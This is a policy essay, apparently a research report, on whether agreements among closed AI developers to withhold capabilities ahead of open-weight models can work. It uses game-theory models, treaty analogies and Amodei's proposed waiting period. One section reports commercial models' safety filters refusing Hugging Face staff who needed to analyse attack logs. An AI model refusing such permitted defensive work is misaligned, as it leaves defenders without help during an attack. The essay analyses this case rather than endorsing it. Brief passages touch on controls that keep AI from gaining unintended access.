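The practical reason for the exclusion is that the framework depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and China "doesn't care about that," according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The administration had considered other measures against Chinese open models, including trade restrictions and making American hosts liable for security breaches. These could discourage businesses from using the models but would do little to stop a criminal who already had a copy.

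Critics disagree about whom excluding open-weight models helps. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, told Axios it could give Chinese open developers a "boost". Fortune (2026) reported the opposite worry, that customers might prefer closed models because they looked government-approved. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that a voluntary framework covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies, according to TechCentral.ie.

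A bigger weakness is that the framework exempts open developers before they publish, which is the only time a duty could work. An unreleased open model can be well above the floor, as GLM-5.3 was at building attacks during Z.ai's two-week delay. A lead-only agreement could require any open developer that signed to give defenders a longer period of early access, then end the duty for everyone once the weights were out.

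Companies have done some of the groundwork for such an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members at the time of its report were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their safety frameworks cover overlapping dangers, including hacking and biological weapons. The frameworks generally set one threshold for a capability that could enable extreme harm and another for whether safeguards make the model acceptable to release. The members could turn these thresholds into a list of capabilities that the agreement would cover.

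Developers have not agreed on a baseline. The Forum's report warns that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers if others proceed with weaker safeguards. A lead-only agreement uses a moving baseline, so it is exposed to the risk creep the Forum also warns about. The agreement could at least require signatories to publish an estimate of the absolute risk each time a duty ended.

A newer commitment covers how companies control their own systems. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed to four layers of protection: internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The controls should also prevent models from gaining access to other systems in unintended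 ways. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. Its protections would be just as necessary if open models caught up. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and could use those meetings to discuss what an agreement limited to their lead over open models should cover.

### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law to slow the use of AI to build better AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and wider measures to pace the frontier. For the limit, Amodei suggested an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models.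 A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

The proposed 90-day wait is nearly as long as the lag by some measures. By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on 3 December. The wait applies to internal research and does not delay public release, so the closed developer could still sell its model before open models caught up.

The wait starts when a developer has built a closed model, but the lag starts only when that model becomes public. Cloutier and colleagues estimated that Claude Fable 5 came out about 114 days after its training finished, so a 90-day wait would have ended about 24 days before its release.

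The wait could still narrow the lead indirectly by slowing the research that produces the next closed model. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated the effect of starting the wait in January 2027 and applying it to every model improvement. The median delay was about two months for the full automation of AI research and three and a half to five months for AI that could do nearly all white-collar work, though Lifland calls both estimates highly uncertain. If closed models came out two months later and open developers kept their pace, a lag of four to eight months would shrink to two to six. But open developers learn from closed models, so they would probably slow down somewhat too.

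No rule ends the wait early because of open-weight models, and none should. The wait is meant to keep people in control of how AI systems build their successors. Another company's open-weight model would not make that process safer at Anthropic or OpenAI.

Anthropic voluntarily adopted a much shorter version. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. The training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research could continue.

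Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, along with a pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

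OpenAI made a related proposal on the same day. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI could surpass people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Like Amodei's wait, this would govern AI beyond today's frontier, where the best open-weight model is little evidence of whether continuing is safe.

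### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said Amodei's plan was regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He argued that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when they sell a single family of models, and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses use.

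Sacks had objected to coordination among companies in September, too. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reported that Sacks told the two companies to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel." Sacks preferred to discipline developers through product liability, which makes them pay for the harm their products cause. Some people who want regulation share his suspicion of the companies. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) criticised Trump's view that no regulation was needed, but warned against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

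Amodei answers that only a law can make every company comply. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported regulation even when accused of regulatory capture. That support does not show that the rules would be fair to smaller competitors. VandeHei and Allen give a stronger reply to the argument about small models. They write that safety advocates have long warned that people can download and customise these models in ways that leave few safeguards.

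A lead-only agreement addresses part of Sacks's objection about costs. A start-up whose models are no better than the best open-weight model would not have to restrict access or pay for vetting. But a small company that trained an exceptional hacking model could still be covered, and it would struggle to vet thousands of customers. A public agency could do the vetting for it.

The cartel objection is harder to answer. Under a lead-only agreement, competitors jointly keep a product off the open market. That can protect the public, but it can also keep prices high and exclude security firms that compete with the approved ones. Expiry limits how long companies can exploit the agreement, provided they do not control the decision that ends it. The export rules let any outside party file a claim that a controlled product is available elsewhere. If an AI agreement did the same, a start-up or a rejected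 security firm could force a decision by submitting evidence that open-weight models had caught up.

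## Whether the floor makes agreements pointless, unstable or self-defeating

An agreement among closed developers can fail even if it doesn't restrict anything people can already get from open-weight models. Critics charge that such agreements are pointless, unstable or self-defeating. An agreement is pointless if it leaves the amount of harm unchanged, unstable if its members do better by leaving, and self-defeating if it increases the harm.

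Suppose that without an agreement, attackers would use closed models to break into 100 companies a year. If the agreement only leads them to break into the same 100 with an open-weight model, it is pointless. If it cuts the number to 40 but any member could earn more by quitting, it is unstable, although it does good while it lasts. If the number rises to 110, perhaps because the companies' own security staff can no longer get help, it is self-defeating. Evidence for one of these criticisms may not support another. For example, a customer who switches to an open model costs a member money, but the switch alone makes nobody less safe.

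### Four closed developers and one outsider

Imagine four closed developers, each with a new capability that is $\ell$ months ahead of the best open-weight model. An outsider publishes open weights and will never sign anything. Each of the four can sell the capability to everyone or hold it back. Holding it back costs a developer

$$c = a\ell + s$$

where $a$ is the profit it gives up for each month of lead withheld, and $s$ is what it loses when frustrated customers take other work to the outsider's model.

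All four developers benefit when one of them prevents harm, because they face fewer attacks and a smaller risk of public backlash. To each of them, one developer's restraint is worth

$$d = v\ell(1-\lambda)$$

Here $v$ is the value of preventing the harm for one month. The offset, $\lambda$, is the share of that harm that returns by another route, for example because attackers use the outsider's model. If $k$ developers hold back, each gains $dk - c$, while a developer that keeps selling gains $dk$.

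*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a game of this form to study treaties, which countries can join or leave freely. It assumes that members decide together, so they abandon restraint once it no longer benefits them as a group.

The following two cases differ only in the sales lost to the outsider. In both, the lead is five months, $a$ is \$10 million, $v$ is \$5 million and the offset is 30%.

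| | Cooperation holds | Cooperation unravels |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost to the outsider ($s$) | \$10 million | \$25 million |
| Cost to each member ($c$) | \$60 million | \$75 million |
| Value to each developer of one member's restraint ($d$) | \$17.5 million | \$17.5 million |
| Each member's gain if all four hold back | \$10 million | −\$5 million |
| Each member's gain if three hold back | −\$7.5 million | −\$22.5 million |

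In the first case, no developer wants to leave the agreement. If one did, the other three would lose money by continuing, so they would leave too, and the first to leave would get nothing instead of \$10 million. In the second case, each developer loses \$5 million even if all four take part.

The number of members an agreement needs is the smallest whole number above

$$\frac{c}{d} = \frac{a + s/\ell}{v(1-\lambda)}$$

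This ratio is 3.4 in the first case, so four members are enough. It is 4.3 in the second, which would take five.

A longer lead helps an agreement work because the sales lost to the outsider are then small compared with the harm prevented. With these figures, the first agreement works if the lead is longer than 2.5 months, and the second needs a lead of more than 6.25 months. A strong open release shortens the lead, so it can break an agreement that was stable the week before. The first agreement also fails if the offset rises above 40%. For deliberate misuse at or below the floor, the offset is close to 100% and $d$ is close to zero, so an agreement is pointless however many members it has. A pointless agreement is also unstable if holding back costs its members anything.

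These figures are invented, and nobody has measured $v$ or $\lambda$ for a real capability. The model also includes only the harm that developers care about, which may be much less than the harm to the public. In the second case, the four developers are together \$20 million short. A government that valued the prevented harm at more than that could rescue the agreement by paying members to stay or fining them for leaving.

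### Cheaper restraint and free riders

Lower costs do not always produce a larger agreement. Suppose holding back costs each developer only \$25 million and everything else stays the same. If all four held back, each would gain \$45 million. But the ratio $c/d$ is 1.4, so restraint is worthwhile with only two members, and the other two can free-ride. The two members gain \$10 million each and the two free riders gain \$35 million each. A free rider that joined would gain only \$27.5 million.

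Barrett found that the same pattern holds generally. Wide cooperation survives when each member is indispensable, which in this game means that the total gain is small. In one example, 150 countries can all cooperate, but each gives up 149 units to receive 150.

One remedy is a minimum participation clause, which cancels the agreement unless all four developers sign, but the threat to cancel is hard to make believable. If one developer left the cheap agreement, the other three would still gain \$27.5 million each by carrying on and nothing by cancelling, so the defector could expect them to carry on. Repeating the game does not help either. Members could punish a breach within weeks, since OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a model every 51 days on average, by Cloutier and colleagues' count. But Barrett showed that, in a game like this one, even very patient players face the same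 limit on how many can cooperate, because they must still prefer punishing a defector to forgiving it.

Some treaties do contain harsh threats. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes the 1911 treaty that protected North Pacific fur seals. If a party broke the rules and the others could not agree on a remedy, any of them could give notice to end the whole treaty nine months later. The treaty had only four parties, all of which would have lost if unrestricted hunting had resumed. FAO concludes that a small group can sustain an agreement that achieves a lot, but a large group usually can't. That is moderately encouraging for AI, since only a handful of companies compete to build the most capable closed models.

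Companies, unlike countries, can also sign a contract and have a court enforce it. Barrett points out that this option is open to firms where the law allows them to cooperate. Otherwise, they may be unable even to negotiate openly. An antitrust exemption would therefore do more to make an agreement stable than any clause the members could write, although it would also increase the risk that they use the agreement as a cartel.

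### When the least careful developer sets the protection

The model adds up each developer's contribution. Deliberate misuse may work differently, because an attacker who can choose among equally capable models will pick the one with the weakest safeguards. If developer $i$ blocks a share $p_i$ of misuse, everyone's protection is then

$$P = \min(p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n)$$

If three developers block 90% of attempts and a fourth blocks 40%, attackers go to the fourth and the protection $P$ is 40%. Hirshleifer (1983) called this the weakest-link rule in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. An open-weight model with removable safeguards blocks almost nothing, so for any capability it offers, $P$ is close to zero whatever the closed developers do. For a capability it lacks, $P$ depends only on the closed developers.

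Hirshleifer found that people underprovide a public good less severely when the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone than when contributions add up. A developer that drops its safeguards can't rely on the others' safeguards, because it has made them ineffective too. In the cheap agreement, a developer that left would lose its whole \$45 million gain, so all four would stay. This rule is less relevant to accidents, which happen to each company's own users. Members could therefore keep to the same agreement on misuse while neglecting accidents.

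Under the weakest-link rule, a developer's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. If it thinks one of them will release the capability anyway, it saves \$25 million by releasing too. In *The Corona-Pandemic*, Caparrós and Finus (2020) argued that countries containing a pandemic face the same kind of game, and that experiments do not support the assumption that people coordinate easily. In *Institution formation in weakest-link games* (Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, 2025), players could set up a formal institution. Standard theory predicted that this would lead them to the best outcome, but they did not consistently reach it. AI developers would need a way to check that the others were holding back, such as the outside testing that several of them already accept.

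Differences between members cause a further problem. Caparrós and Finus, in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, found that coordination fails among unlike players unless some of them pay others. Open and closed developers differ greatly, because publishing strong weights may be an open developer's best way to attract users. Closed developers could pay open ones to delay, much as the fur seal treaty gave Canada and Japan a share of the pelts that Russia and the United States took on land in return for giving up hunting at sea. But only a few countries were hunting those seals, whereas many companies can train a strong open model. If Z.ai were paid to wait, Moonshot AI could still release its own model, and other developers might be encouraged to build models strong enough that they would be paid to wait too.

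### What carries over from environmental treaties

Leakage has troubled climate agreements for decades. If some countries limit emissions, energy-intensive industries may expand in countries that don't, which cancels part of the cut. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol partly for this reason. Canada and Japan then worried about leakage too, and insisted on easier terms before ratifying.

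Leakage could in principle make a climate agreement self-defeating. *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (Babiker, 2005) estimated that leakage could reach 130% under some assumptions, so that cutting emissions in rich countries would raise the world total. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives Babiker's full range as 25% to 130% and cites other studies that make rates above 100% look unlikely. The high estimates assumed economies of scale, strategic competition and firms selling identical products. AI has large economies of scale, because training a model costs far more than copying it. But open and closed models are close substitutes only at or near the floor, so the conditions for very high leakage are less fully met when an agreement covers closed models with a large lead over open ones.

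The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt with leakage successfully. Its members agreed to ban trade with non-members in those chemicals and products containing them, but never had to impose the ban because the threat was enough. They also paid poorer countries' costs of complying.

FAO is less sure how much the ozone treaty changed. An American government study from 1988 put the benefits to the United States of acting alone at \$1,373 billion and the costs at \$21 billion, so the country had a strong reason to act without a treaty. Barrett accepts that ozone was an easier problem than climate change but thinks the treaty still made a huge difference. In AI, the equivalent easy case is stopping a company's own agents from attacking other people's computers. OpenAI delayed Astra without any agreement, so an agreement on that subject might be easy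 to keep and add little.

An AI agreement cannot use the same kind of trade ban, because people can copy an open model freely once it is published. A factory making banned chemicals needs customers, and customs officers can stop its shipments. Members of an AI agreement could refuse to host an outsider's model or to sell the outsider computing power. That might influence the outsider before it publishes the model, but afterwards people can use the model without buying anything from the outsider.

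Free copying can also make leakage less dangerous. A steelmaker outside a climate agreement earns money from every customer it gains and can use that money to build another furnace. Z.ai earns nothing when someone downloads GLM-5.2, and may earn nothing when a customer rents the model from another company. Fireworks, a hosting company, was by itself processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. Losing sales on that scale can hurt closed developers without giving open developers the same amount to spend on research.

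The analogy also breaks down because a release is permanent. A country that joins a climate treaty late can still cut its emissions, and players in Barrett's repeated game can return to cooperation after a punishment. Closed developers that loosen their safeguards for a month can likewise tighten them again. But once anyone publishes weights, the capability stays public, and an open developer that signs the agreement the next day can restrict only its future models.

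### Users who turned to open models

The best-documented case of leakage comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models' safety filters blocked the real attack commands and malicious code that the staff had to submit, because the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Fortune (2026) reported that the models that refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

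Those refusals protected very little. Reading attack logs was already below the floor, as Hugging Face showed by doing it with a downloaded model, and the attacker was not relying on Claude. Switching to that model also kept stolen credentials and other sensitive data inside the company. Some security teams would choose a local model for that reason even if closed models never refused. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have one ready before an attack, so closed developers could lose this kind of work permanently. Hugging Face also said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

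David Sacks objected to limiting American models "on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", as reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). He also said Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders can't have their tools refusing to examine malicious code, or their accounts flagged, in the middle of an attack. Delangue runs a business built on open models, but the company's experience supports the complaint.

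An agreement could make this kind of leakage worse. When one company refuses a request, the customer can try a closed rival. If all the closed developers have agreed to refuse, the customer can turn only to the outsider. However, each member would lose fewer customers to other members, so it would lose less revenue than if it restrained itself alone.

Customers can also leave because they fear losing access altogether. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the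 frustration this caused among customers across the security and technology industries.

Z.ai used the moment to announce that it would publish GLM-5.2 that week, saying that advanced AI should not "be withdrawn at any time" (Quartz, 2026). Shares in its parent company rose as much as 48% the next trading day before losing some of the gain. Investors evidently expected Z.ai to win customers, but the share price doesn't show how many switched. JPMorgan also raised its target for the shares that day, which may explain part of the rise. Bank of America's analysts also gave customers' move a different explanation, the rising price of American models.

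The government order suddenly took whole products away from people already using them. An agreement that withheld one hacking capability before anyone relied on it should drive away fewer customers. The episode is better evidence that customers value dependable access than that they punish caution. Anthropic disputed the order with a version of the availability argument, saying that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could already do what had worried the government.

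### When leakage would increase harm

Lost customers make restraint more expensive, but an agreement is self-defeating only if the offset exceeds 100%. Suppose it denies attackers the closed models they would have used for 100 break-ins. Some attackers carry out their break-ins with an open model instead. Other break-ins succeed only because defenders couldn't get help from a closed model. With invented figures, the offset might look like this:

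| Capability withheld | Treatment of defenders | Break-ins using the open model | Extra break-ins because defenders lack help | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well above the floor | Vetted access | 25 | 5 | 30% |
| Well above the floor | Refused | 25 | 40 | 65% |
| At the floor | Vetted access | 95 | 2 | 97% |
| At the floor | Refused | 95 | 10 | 105% |

Refusing defenders does the most damage well above the floor, where they have no good substitute. Most attackers have no substitute there either, so the refusals don't make the agreement self-defeating, but they can make it collapse. In the stable case with four developers, an offset of 65% would raise the number of members needed from four to seven.

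At the floor, attackers and defenders can both use the open model, so the outcome depends on who switches to it faster. Hugging Face was able to switch during the attack because it had its own servers and expert staff, which many defenders lack. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called Delangue's claims for open models overstated, arguing that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Papadatos was arguing against publishing dangerous capabilities, but the same difference in speed is also a reason for closed developers not to refuse hospitals help that gangs can get from an open model.

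Restraint could also backfire if the outsider used the revenue from its new customers to improve its model sooner. This is less likely than the harm to defenders. If an agreement delayed a capability by five months and the extra revenue sped up the open model by one, the public would still gain four months of delay. Holding a closed model back also keeps open developers from training on its answers, which may slow them down.

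Expiry rules and vetted access address the cases where the offset is highest, but both must be administered well. If an agreement's members took months to vet a hospital, or to admit that an open model had caught up, the agreement could do harm during those months.

### Benefits that do not depend on the floor

Some benefits of restraint remain even if attackers can get everything they want elsewhere. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies known for safety may earn a "trust premium", which helps them attract customers, win partnerships and hire talented staff. A good safety record could also protect a company's reputation after an accident. Free riders can't share these benefits, because they go to the company that earns them.

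In the model, contracts from customers who want a careful supplier reduce the cost of membership. If each member gained \$20 million from such contracts, the cost in the failing case would drop from \$75 million to \$55 million. All four developers would then gain \$15 million each, and three could not carry on without the fourth, so the agreement would hold. It is uncertain whether customers would pay that much. A bank may value a careful supplier, but a security firm that needs help testing attacks may see the same safeguards as a defect.

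Legal liability may also discourage members from leaving. A company that signs an agreement to guard a capability has recorded in writing that it considers the capability dangerous. If it later quit and harm followed, it would struggle to call that harm unforeseeable. The existence of an equally dangerous open model may not excuse it, just as one mine owner's carelessness may not excuse another's in the asbestos example. Williams and colleagues raise this as a possibility, without a full legal analysis. Fear of liability could also keep companies from signing.

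Shared standards can prepare the way for law. Williams and colleagues think companies that act early will have more influence over later rules, which critics may reasonably find suspicious. The public could still benefit, because lawmakers would have tests and vetting procedures that companies had already tried. A law can also bind companies that would never have joined voluntarily. It can't bind a developer in another country, but it leaves fewer free riders.

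Finally, outsiders may adopt some restraint themselves. Z.ai gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and delayed releasing its weights for two weeks. It did so four months after Anthropic began a much longer programme of restricted access, though this doesn't prove that Z.ai was following Anthropic's example. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that Chinese officials have been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, open and closed, since June 2026. They have decided nothing, and the options range from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. If China chose the strictest option, the floor elsewhere would rise more slowly and closed developers would lose fewer customers to open-weight models. The model's assumption that an outsider never holds back may therefore be too pessimistic.

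### Which charge holds when

Agreements are largely pointless against deliberate misuse that the best open-weight model already makes possible, provided that the people they are meant to stop can find and run that model. Refusing to read attack logs is a good example. Agreements can still limit misuse of capabilities that only closed models have, such as Astra's ability to break into hardened systems in September 2026. They can also reduce accidents and misaligned behaviour by closed models, because those risks come from deploying the closed models themselves, whatever open models can do.

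Instability is the more serious problem for an agreement that covers only the lead. It can hold among a few developers if the lead is several months long, defenders keep their access and members can check on one another. It becomes fragile when an open model is about to catch up, or when one closed developer would gain much more than the others by selling first. Nobody knows how much developers value preventing harm, so relying on goodwill alone would be unwise. Enforceable contracts or a law would make the agreement much more stable.

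An agreement is likely to be self-defeating only if it covers capabilities near the floor and hinders defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face's experience shows how that could happen in security work, but there is no evidence that restraint has increased the total number of successful attacks. The risk is probably smaller for agreements that restrict help with making pathogens, because few people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous instructions, and those who do usually work for institutions that a developer can identify and vet.
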